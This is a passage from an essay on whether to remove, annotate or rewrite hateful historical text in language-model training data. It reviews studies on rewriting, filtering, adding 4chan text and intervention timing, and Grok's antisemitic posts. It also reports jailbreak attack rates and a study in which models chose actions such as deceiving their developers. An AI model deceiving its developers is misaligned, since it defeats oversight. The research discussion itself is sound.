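This method leaves the film whole and lets the audience respond. Someone who found a scene persuasive can say why, and the speaker can address that reason instead of having to guess it in advance, as the Munich editors did. But every screening needs a competent speaker, so few people will see the more obscure films.

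A corpus builder could put an introduction in front of the *Gazette*'s column, but pretraining has no equivalent of the discussion. The closest thing is a user later asking the finished assistant about the column.

### Proportions without a floor plan

A corpus builder can imitate a curator most easily by changing the proportions of the material. The September 11 museum in New York shrank its pictures of the 19 hijackers to the size of stamps, and a builder can similarly include less propaganda and more writing by its victims.

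The Washington museum has tried something like this on the web. In the white paper by Lee and colleagues, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman recall that around 2000, people who asked a search engine whether the Holocaust had really happened tended to get sites run by deniers. Reputable institutions had never thought to answer the question. The museum expanded its online material and worked with Google to make it more prominent. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman ask whether similar methods could work for language models. Some researchers have tested a related idea by adding documents about good conduct to training data.

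The comparison with search is encouraging because it suggests that builders should look for gaps. If the *Gazette* is the only source on the Marrish in a corpus, adding a single memoir by a Marrish woman could make a large difference. But a search engine returns separate pages, whereas a model learns from all of them at once. Elsewhere in the white paper, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, report that language models often get well-known events right but describe them with stock phrases, tidy morals and misplaced optimism. They call this "Holocaust vibe" and attribute it to the way models generalise from their training text. Post-training for a pleasant tone may also contribute. Adding more museum texts could make the descriptions more accurate but leave them bland.

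Proportions also have less influence when the user supplies a strong cue. If a builder repeats Marrish memoirs six times, as the Common Pile did with Wikipedia, the model should be more likely to draw on them when a user asks a neutral question about the Marrish. The repetition will help much less if the user types the first two sentences of the column, since the memoirs rarely begin that way.

The builder has even less control over which documents appear together. Before training, software normally shuffles the documents, joins them into a long stream and cuts the stream into pieces of equal length. A corpus of one trillion tokens yields about 244 million pieces of 4,096 tokens each. If the column and a Marrish resident's reply are separate short documents, the chance that they land in the same piece is about one in 244 million. Even if they do, some developers prevent the model from using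 one document to predict another.

A museum visitor can look from the poster to the booklet, but this process has no equivalent step. To get the same effect, the builder has to join the column and the reply into a single document before the shuffle, and keep that document short enough that the software does not split the two.

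## The case for rewriting, and who answers for the new text

A builder who attaches a reply to the *Harbour Gazette*'s column still has to make sure the software keeps the two together. Rewriting avoids this problem because the new text can carry its context in every sentence. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Safety Pretraining* and tried it on a large scale.

Advocates of rewriting agree with advocates of removal that post-training hides what a model learned in pretraining without erasing it. But they think that deleting every harmful page also deletes history and science, and leaves a model unprepared for difficult subjects. They compare the model to a child, since adults keep small children away from violence and racism, then introduce these subjects in a classroom, with explanations. A rewritten document should work like such a lesson, teaching the model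 about the Holocaust and its consequences without teaching it to write the propaganda.

### From harm score to classroom script

Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper programs, one of them trained on such examples, then scored the corpus, and each page received the higher of its two scores. Mild swearing scores 1, and a passing mention of politics or religion can score 2. Stereotypes and prejudiced remarks "without aggressive intent" score 3, slurs and extremist beliefs 4, and hate speech and threats 5.

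Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model (8 billion parameters), rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. For each page, the software picked one of twelve formats at random. The paper prints the instructions for seven: a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a children's video, a conversation between friends, and one between a parent and child. All seven are for pupils aged about 11 to 14. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of new text, roughly two-fifths the size of Harvard's book collection.

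The researchers tried several versions of the instructions. When they asked for a summary with some context, the model produced sanitised text that often skipped important details. When they asked for a disclaimer at the start, the output was wordy and still left things out. They got the best results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to students with "malleable minds". The model had to keep every idea, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context.

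The rule about single sentences favours rewriting over annotation, because software that splits documents can separate a note from the passage it concerns. A sentence such as "The columnist unfairly blamed the Marrish for the dismissals" contains its own correction, so it works wherever the document is split.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers instead had a model write a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant declines and explains why. They then had the dialogues turned into articles with a moral lesson. The promise that facts survive therefore applies only to the milder pages. The *Gazette*'s column contains no slur and might score 3, in which case the rewriter should keep the two hundred dismissals. If it scored 4, there would be no reason for the refusal to include them. Most Nazi pamphlets would presumably score that high, so this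 method would replace them with a lesson on good conduct.

The low threshold also brings in a lot of ordinary writing. For example, a sober local history that briefly mentions a religious dispute could be rewritten as the script of a children's video.

Maini and colleagues say their models keep critical knowledge, but the evidence is limited. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them nine standard tests. A model trained on the raw pages averaged 42.8%, and one trained on safe pages plus rewritten ones averaged 43.5%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall most directly, the score fell from 35.2% to 33.0%. These differences are small, and none of the nine tests is devoted to the history that rewriting is meant to preserve. The researchers cared more about safety, and report that their full set of measures cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

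### A postcard from Duluth

In June 1920 a mob in Duluth, Minnesota, took three Black circus workers from the city jail and hanged them from a light pole. A photograph of the bodies became a postcard. Maini and colleagues use an online catalogue entry for this postcard as their example of rewriting. The entry gives the city and year and describes two of the Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. It adds that such postcards "were popular souvenirs in the U.S." The rest of the page is a copyright line, a category name and an empty comment section.

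The model turned the entry into a conversation between a child and a parent. The child has seen an old postcard of people hanging from trees and asks what is going on. The parent says it is a sad picture from a time when some people in the country did "very hurtful things" called lynchings. When the child asks why, the parent blames racism and a lack of respect for "people who are different from us".

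| Kept | Lost | Made up or added |
|---|---|---|
| The object is an old postcard | Duluth, Minnesota | The parent and the child |
| It shows people hanging | The year 1920 | The trees |
| The word "lynchings" | The number of victims, and that they were Black | The explanation of the motive |
| | The trade in such postcards as souvenirs | The reassurance that everyone is equal |

The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, so later lines may restore some of these details. But the opening already breaks the instruction to keep every idea, and it doesn't even say plainly that anyone died.

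The most serious fault in the rewrite is the loss of the souvenirs. Somebody printed the postcards, shops or photographers sold them, and customers bought them, so approval of the killing extended well beyond the mob. In the rewrite, the guilt belongs to "some people". The trees are a smaller fault, but they move the crime from a street corner in a northern city to the rural scene that many readers already associate with lynching. The words "different from us" place the parent and child outside the group that the mob attacked, since a Black family in Duluth would hardly talk about the postcard that way.

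The original entry was not hateful in the first place. It described a hateful object in three plain sentences, so the rewriter had no hatred to take out. A museum label could be just as short and still tell visitors more:

> This postcard is from 1920. On 15 June that year a mob took Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie from the Duluth jail and hanged them from a light pole. Men in the crowd posed with the bodies. Postcards like this one sold as souvenirs.

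This invented label restores the victims' names, which the catalogue entry also lacked.

Asking the model for a museum label instead of a conversation would not necessarily help. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five older, mid-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. It paired a factual account of each event with a documented distortion, then requested text about the event in eleven formats. The models strayed from the factual account most often in museum labels, social media posts, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often in fact checks, structured records and history textbooks. One prompt asked for a label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957, meaning the explosion of a radioactive waste tank in the Urals. The model invented a burst dam that had swept away villages.

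Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of the answers to neutral requests were no closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. Few of these endorsed the distortion outright. The most common fault overall was softening or omitting the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". The phrase "very hurtful things" softens the facts in the same way.

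Other language models judged the answers, and no professional historians took part, although the judges' majority verdict matched that of human raters in 86.2% of a small sample. The error rates do not apply directly to rewriting, because the tested models answered from memory, while a rewriting model has the source in its context. The comparison between formats is more useful. Rewriting a source as a factual record would probably lose less accuracy than rewriting it as a family conversation.

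### Documents nobody wrote

Rewriting fills a corpus with podcasts and talks that never happened. Maini and colleagues instructed the model to make its moral articles look as if they "could naturally appear on educational websites", but did not ask it to state that a model had written them. An archivist would regard this as false provenance, since the text is designed to resemble a kind of document that it is not.

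Invented details could also accumulate. If the average rewrite were 1,000 tokens long, 100 billion tokens would be 100 million documents. If one document in a hundred contained an invention like the trees, a million documents would be affected. Maini and colleagues studied samples while they improved their instructions, but they report no count of factual errors in the finished text.

The researchers counted harmful phrases, including "mob lynching" and "commit genocide", and found that rewriting made them much less frequent. This fall could mean that the corpus contains less incitement, or less history. The researchers acknowledge that the count should not reach zero, because explaining a sensitive subject requires some of the same words.

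Rewriting also removes period language. "While they stay, our own sons will stand idle" is not safe when read alone, so a rewriter has to replace it with a report that the columnist blamed a minority unfairly. That report loses the columnist's technique, which is to write about wages and sons without stating any hatred of the Marrish, and leave readers to draw the conclusion. A model trained only on such reports might learn that newspapers scapegoated minorities without learning what scapegoating looked like on the page, and could then miss the same technique in a new article. A historian who wanted a vintage model would have no use for the rewritten text.

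Defenders of rewriting, like defenders of removal, can answer that the originals remain in the archives and that a training corpus is not an archive. Encyclopedias, textbooks and translations also replace a source's words, and people do not call them forgeries.

This is a good answer to the charge that rewriting destroys evidence. It is less convincing for users, because someone who asks a chatbot about Duluth will rarely look for the postcard. The comparison with encyclopedias also has limits, because readers know that an encyclopedia article is a later account. A rewrite that reports the columnist's attack on the Marrish meets that standard, and a builder could store a link to the scan beside it. A version that mentions only the dismissals does not meet it, nor does one that invents a family discussing the column. The objection from truth is therefore much stronger against those two kinds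 of rewriting than against an honest report.

### Who wrote the trees?

When Zimmermann found mistakes in the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf*, he could name the editors responsible, and they could defend themselves or correct the notes. But no person decided to put trees in the Duluth conversation. Likewise, a language model writes the replacement texts in Common Corpus, so no person decides what they say.

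Maini and colleagues answer for their method by publishing their instructions and the rewritten corpus for anyone to inspect, which is more openness than most developers offer. But the instructions contain editorial decisions that historians would want to argue about. Four of the seven printed formats must end on a positive or reassuring note, and the children's video should include "gentle humor" without trivialising the subject. Training a model on billions of tokens in that tone would probably worsen the "Holocaust vibe" that the researchers in Los Angeles found in chatbots' answers.

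Whoever writes the instructions has a lot of power, because models tend to follow them. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly requested the distorted version of an event, the share of answers that departed from the factual account rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. A developer with a political aim could reuse Maini and colleagues' pipeline and change only the prompt.

### Musk's plan to correct human knowledge

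Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and the AI company xAI, proposed something like this in a post that VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users* dates to 21 June 2025. He wrote that xAI would use the next version of its chatbot, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain the model on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage. Atlanta Black Star's *Embarrassed Elon Musk Vows to Rewrite the Entire Corpus of Human Knowledge* (2025) reproduces the post.

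Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Holocaust deniers were among those who responded, according to *Elon Musk Gives Antisemites a Chance to Rewrite History* (Weaponized Spaces).

In early July xAI added a line to Grok's instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Because xAI changed the chatbot's instructions, the episode gives little indication of what retraining on a rewritten corpus would do. It does suggest that a company can badly misjudge the effect of one sentence, and a misjudged sentence in a rewriting prompt would be applied to millions of documents.

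Technology commentators were the first to criticise the plan. Marcus called it "Straight out of 1984" in *Who controls the past,’ ran the Party slogan, ‘controls the future*. Historians do not seem to have answered the post directly, but several have discussed the wider danger. In Salon's *Trump and Musk both want to control America’s history* (2026), the art historian Sonja Drimmer responds to Musk's later promise of a "historically accurate" AI film of the *Odyssey*. Drimmer argues that AI cannot produce an accurate picture of the past, even with more data, because it gives the most weight to whatever privileged institutions preserved in the greatest numbers. This argument goes too far if applied to every factual question, but it is a fair warning about the Marrish, who appear in the *Gazette* mainly as the targets of other people's complaints.

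Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025) collects other views. Aanchal Malhotra, a historian of the partition of India, finds the scale at which AI could rewrite history terrifying. Romila Thapar, a historian of ancient India, expects a flood of forged documents and wants historians to learn how to detect them. Peter Frankopan of Oxford is calmer and points out that forgery is as old as writing. PJ Thum, a Singaporean historian whom officials questioned for hours about his work, thinks the worst case already exists in countries where the state enforces an official history. Malhotra and Thum are each right about part of the problem. Governments managed to rewrite history without language models, but they needed many cooperative writers and teachers to do what a pipeline can do with a prompt and enough computers.

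In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that puts a small part of the plan into practice. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) quotes him as saying that his team told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* describes Grokipedia as both a reference work and training data for Grok.

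*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that much of Grokipedia is highly derivative of Wikipedia, but with many more citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that such sources make up 6% of Grokipedia's citations, twice Wikipedia's share, and counts 42 citations to the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Tuquero also found unsupported additions. For example, the article on the Canadian singer Feist says that her father died in 2021 but cites a magazine article from 2017.

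Wikipedia shows every change to an article and lets readers argue with its editors. Grokipedia accepted suggestions from users, but when Tuquero examined it, readers could not see earlier edits or tell whether a person or Grok decided on corrections. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that she told the chatbot about errors in an entry on her work and waited about two weeks for a correction.

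Musk and Maini's team have very different aims in rewriting a corpus, but both let a model decide how to change each document. "Adding missing information" requires somebody to choose which information to add. The equal wages at the cannery and the Marrish trade unionist's complaint could each fill a gap in the *Gazette*'s column, but they would have opposite effects on the reader.

### What Holocaust institutions ask for

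Holocaust organisations mostly want developers to use better sources and talk to experts. Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust* reports on a briefing that the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex presented to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who leads the research, argues that chatbots repeat the most famous stories and obscure the rest. She wants museums and archives to digitise their holdings and expertise systematically, with accurate and standardised descriptions, so that AI companies have good data. She also wants companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google to discuss their safeguards with the lab and the United Nations.

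The briefing criticises filters that make the Holocaust invisible. It reports that OpenAI's image generator, when asked for pictures of the Holocaust, would offer only substitutes such as a wreath, elderly hands and a barbed wire fence. Richardson-Walden prefers this to false images but thinks it stops people from learning. The Duluth conversation has a similar weakness, since it offers a suitable mood in place of the event. Richardson-Walden's proposals favour adding well-described originals over rewriting them.

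In June 2026 historians, educators and memorial staff met at the House of the Wannsee Conference, a memorial in the Berlin villa where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. According to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's conference report, *Is AI Writing History?*, AI-generated work can be useful in teaching, but nobody should be able to mistake it for an authentic historical representation. One panel concluded that compulsory labels would not be enough and called for shared European guidelines and legal limits. The panel was concerned mainly with fake Holocaust images and disinformation, as were more than 30 memorials that had demanded action against "fake history" on social media that January. Applied to training data, the report's principle would still rule out an unmarked conversation between an invented parent and child.

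Politicians have asked about training data more directly. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks whether xAI considers or limits bias in its training sets, and whether it tests for antisemitism before releasing an update. A company could answer both questions without showing the data to outsiders.

These requests provide a role for experts and institutions, but do not specify one for the communities that the texts attacked. Archivists go further when they let Indigenous communities set the terms of access to their own records. People in Duluth, who opened a memorial to Clayton, Jackson and McGhie in 2003, could have told a developer about the light pole.

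No community could review 100 million rewritten documents, but historians and members of the affected groups could revise the few pages of instructions that produce them, then check a random sample of the results against the originals. If they found no invented facts in 300 documents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the rewritten documents contained any. The developer could also publish the reviewers' names and provide a contact for complaints, as the developer of *Wieszcz-XIX* did. Reviewers would sometimes disagree, as Charlotte Knobloch and the Central Council of Jews did over the Munich edition, and someone at the company would still have to choose the wording of the instructions.

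## Whether removal makes a model safer

Maini and colleagues tested removing harmful pages as well as rewriting them. A model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything.

### From raw pages to moral lessons

Maini and colleagues gave all their 1.7-billion-parameter models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then trained the finished assistants a little further on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even harmless training like this can weaken a model's refusals. Finally, they sent the models requests from public collections of harmful prompts and measured the attack success rate. The table also gives each model's accuracy on TriviaQA, the quiz of factual questions.

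| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| The same plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any harmful text does not learn to recognise it, and so cannot respond to it properly. Suppose post-training includes a few hundred examples of refusing to write hateful articles, none of them about the Marrish. A model that has already learned what scapegoating looks like can connect the refusals with scapegoating in general, and will probably refuse to write a new column for the *Harbour Gazette*. A model without that knowledge may learn to refuse only requests worded like the examples.

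This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a poor test of the removal most people have in mind. The "safest" pages were only those that scored 0 for harm, so even a passing mention of politics could exclude a page. Someone who wants to remove the *Gazette*'s column is unlikely to want to remove every page that mentions an election.

The later rows are also hard to interpret. Refusal dialogues train a model in exactly the behaviour the test measures, so an improvement there is unsurprising. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, which is more interesting because most of them explain a subject without refusing anything. Refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points and moral education by another 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. The additions clearly helped, but apart from versions with warning tags, no model was trained on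 the unaltered pages with the same additions, so these figures don't show whether removing the originals contributed anything.

### Recognising hatred without having read it

Two years earlier, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had found that filtering toxic text out of training data weakens a model's ability to recognise it. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the Pile and the web corpus C4. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums.

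The strictest filter removed 39% of C4. Compared with the unfiltered model, it cut toxic output by 52.1% and reduced the model's ability to detect toxic text by 5.2%. A milder filter, which removed 14%, cut toxic output by 23.8% and detection by only 1.6%. Removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores improved detection by 1.4% but raised toxic output by 15.6%.

Longpre and colleagues recommended putting detection ahead of reducing toxic output, because later training can curb what a model writes. A developer might still accept a small loss of detection to halve toxic output, but the loss varied between tests. On the hardest part of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers, the strictest filter lowered the detection score from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. On ToxiGen, which tests for subtle prejudice against minorities, the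 score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The *Gazette*'s column is closer to the text in ToxiGen. However, the researchers trained every model on labelled examples before testing detection, which may have hidden larger differences between the models.

One of their experiments is fairly close to a decision about whether to remove old print. They removed all the books from the Pile, about 7% of the corpus, including the Project Gutenberg classics and many modern works. Toxic output fell by 6.2%, toxicity detection by 1.3%, and the average score on question-answering tests by 2.7. The books therefore contributed some toxicity, but they also helped the model recognise it and made the model considerably more useful in general.

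In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without propaganda might similarly recognise a text as unfamiliar but be unable to distinguish the *Gazette*'s columnist from someone parodying him. The method of removal also mattered. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

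### Adding text from 4chan

If exposure helps a model recognise hatred, adding some hateful text could make the finished assistant safer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and added 4chan posts until these made up between 5% and 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding 4chan posts did not reduce the amount of clean text. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

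They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They used a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They also used "steering", which changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To steer a model, researchers find a direction in its activations that corresponds to toxicity, then push the activations the other way as the model writes.

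The next table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10%. The toxicity scores are Perspective ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method damaged the model's general ability. Lower is better on both measures.

| Method | ToxiGen, 0% → 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% → 10% | Loss, 0% → 10% |
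|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |

Without any treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Strong steering greatly reduced toxicity but also raised the loss. At a loss of 2.62, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 14, and at 3.23, about 1 in 25. Weak steering and DPO offer a better trade-off between toxicity and loss.

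Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data. With larger shares, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With DPO, the ToxiGen score rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

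$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are directions of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction does not overlap with any other, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept's. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, rare patterns overlapped the most with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If a language model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with those for anger or politics, so pushing against toxicity would also disturb those concepts.

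The evidence from the real models is weaker. Simple classifiers were about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text when they used activations from the model trained on 25% 4chan data than when they used activations from the clean model. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, 46% of attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained on 10% 4chan data, but the test used only 200 requests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

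The effect of removing old books depends on their share of the training data. Even if 5% of Harvard's collection were prejudiced, that text would make up less than 0.1% of a recent general-purpose model's corpus, and the web data would still contain plenty of hateful text. Removing the old books would therefore be unlikely to leave such a model unable to recognise bigotry. The argument for exposure is more relevant to developers who rely on openly licensed text.

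### When to add the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received this material from the start, others received it after 20% or 60% of training, and one trained on safe pages throughout.

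The safe-only base model was the least safe of the four under standard decoding, in which the program picks each token from the ten most likely. It continued the openings of harmful texts most often. The safest base models received the additions after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Once the researchers had post-trained the models and trained them further on maths, starting the additions at 0% or 20% worked best. But when the researchers attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks under standard decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference.

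None of the four models was trained on the unaltered web pages, so the experiment supports adding rewritten text and refusals to safe pages but cannot confirm that removal is worse than leaving everything in. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models received different amounts of added text, but point out that more of it did not consistently make a model safer. This suggests that timing matters too.

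Their TriviaQA results don't clearly show that removal destroys knowledge. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the additions from the start. But the model that received the additions after 60% of training scored 5.8%, even though it had seen a good deal of rewritten text. In the earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues, training on only the safest pages lowered the TriviaQA score by just 0.6 points, and adding rewritten pages lowered it further.

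The quiz format may explain part of this. Sam and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, so a model could know a fact and still fail to answer in the required form. The rewritten text contains many conversations, which may have taught the models trained on it to give direct answers. Repeating the quiz with a few worked examples would help separate knowledge from familiarity with the format.

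### What changed besides the hatred

A filter that removes hateful pages also changes the corpus in other ways. If it drops a third of the documents, the developer must train on less text, repeat what is left or add text from elsewhere. The remaining text may also contain less politics, history and conversation. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller corpus may explain why their filtered models did worse at answering questions.

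The change of subject matter is a harder problem. Removing every page that scores above 0 takes out the *Gazette*'s column, but it may also take out the Marrish woman's memoir and the historian's chapter. If the model then fails to recognise scapegoating, the cause may be the loss of the column or only the loss of descriptions of it. In the comparison by Maini and colleagues, rewritten pages improved results, which suggests that a model can learn at least part of what it needs from descriptions. That is encouraging for people who, like Adler, would rather teach from scholarship than from the source.

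Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the quantity of text better, though they studied writing about AI systems instead of hatred. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered out about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. They repeated remaining documents to keep the total amount of text the same.

The researchers then asked the models, as AI assistants, to choose between a responsible action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers. The unfiltered base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%, so removal helped. But a third model, trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% extra text showing AI systems behaving well, chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the three models chose the harmful action 40%,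 22% and 6% of the time, respectively.

These results are evidence against a general rule that removal backfires. They also suggest that adding good examples can achieve more than deleting bad ones. A builder might, for example, add memoirs by Marrish residents. But the results may not apply to a model's picture of a minority, because they concern its picture of how an AI assistant behaves, and the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants.

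Another of their models was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose harmful actions 51% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model, but after post-training it chose them less often than the unfiltered model did. This resembles the 4chan result, in which bad text visibly harmed the base model but made it easier to correct later.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering the training images made unsafe pictures less common, but that later training on exclusively safe images made them more common again in every version. It reports a rise of about nine percentage points even for models whose original training set contained no images labelled unsafe. Harmless further training can therefore undo some of the benefit of removal, as well as weaken refusals.

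Model size is a further reason for caution. Most of these language models have one to two billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. A larger model can learn more from scattered mentions, so it might learn to recognise propaganda from only a few quotations in history books, and might also learn to imitate it.

### What the tests ask

None of these experiments was designed to measure whether a model holds antisemitic views, denies the Holocaust or knows the history of Nazi persecution. An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. These requests cover crimes such as hacking and fraud as well as hatred, and the two papers on safety pretraining report rates pooled across them. A model's pooled rate could therefore improve because it has become much better at refusing to write malware, even if it is no better at refusing to defend a deportation.

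Complying is also different from believing, in whatever sense a model believes anything. A model may write an article denying the Holocaust on request, yet answer correctly when a pupil asks how many Jews the Nazis murdered. Another may refuse to write the article but tell the pupil that historians disagree. The second model would do better on a test of whether models comply with such requests, even though it would be worse for the pupil.

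The Perspective classifier was trained to detect profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity in online comments, so the *Gazette*'s polite column would probably score low. TriviaQA is a general quiz, so a model could lose all its knowledge of pogroms and still get the same overall score.

Some organisations do test models for antisemitism directly. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, announced results from more than 25,000 conversations with six models in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). It divided the subject into 37 categories. These include Holocaust denial and the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot, according to Jewish Louisville's *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*. In one test, researchers asked models to summarise an article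 denying the Holocaust and write talking points supporting it. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that models earned more points if they refused and explained why. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21.

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* scores 17 models on historical accuracy, including whether they counter revisionism, though it calls its data preliminary.

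These questions are more relevant, but the scores are not enough to settle the dispute over removal. Claude and Grok differ in their training text, size, post-training and instructions, any of which might explain the gap between them. To learn what removal does, researchers would have to put such questions to models that differ only in how their developers handled hateful documents in the training data.

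### An experiment with historical propaganda

A team could begin with a large set of hateful documents from old newspapers, books and pamphlets, and a much larger corpus of ordinary text. It would train one model on the documents intact. For a second, it would replace them with harmless articles from the same publications and years, to keep the quantity, period and style of the text roughly the same. A third model would get the documents with notes attached, a fourth would get them with other sources placed around them, and a fifth would get them rewritten to report what the authors said. A sixth would be trained without the hateful documents or the later writing about them. Comparing the second model with the sixth would show whether a model needs the propaganda itself or only descriptions of it.

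All six versions would train on the same number of tokens and receive the same post-training. The team would train each version three times, since models trained on identical text can still differ by chance. It would test them as base models, as finished assistants and after harmless further training.

The team should measure several things separately:

- **Knowledge.** Historians would write questions about events, laws and victims, including obscure ones, and the team would give every model the same worked examples.
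- **Denial.** The models would answer neutral questions about atrocities, then the same questions from a user who hints that the figures are exaggerated. The team could also compare the probabilities that base models give to true and false accounts.
- **Recognition.** The models would sort unseen columns from parodies, court rulings and memoirs that quote them. Some columns would attack groups absent from the training text.
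- **Unprompted prejudice.** The models would continue ordinary sentences that mention no group, as in the tests of *Wieszcz-XIX*.
- **Compliance.** The models would receive direct requests for propaganda and for arguments denying atrocities.

Refusals should be counted separately in the recognition test, because a careless marker could mistake them for ignorance. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) found that one version of Meta's Llama refused to classify posts more often than any other model compared. Clearer step-by-step instructions reduced its refusals almost to zero.

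The test for unprompted prejudice would need many prompts because such remarks are rare. If 1.2% of an intact model's continuations were prejudiced, as estimated for the largest *Wieszcz-XIX* model, the team would need about 3,900 prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting that removal had halved the rate.

This work would not be especially expensive by the standards of AI research. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for six or seven days per model, or about 5,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, 18 such models would cost about $180,000. Li and colleagues trained each of their smaller models in under 200 processor-hours, so a first attempt with 18 models of that size would cost about $7,000 in computing.

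An even simpler pilot could reuse data from 4chan. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the forum's politics board, removing abuse while keeping useful information. Training one small model on the original messages and another on the rewritten ones would compare the two treatments directly. The pilot would not test writing like that of the *Gazette*'s columnist, who never swears.

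## What a model learns from an annotated document

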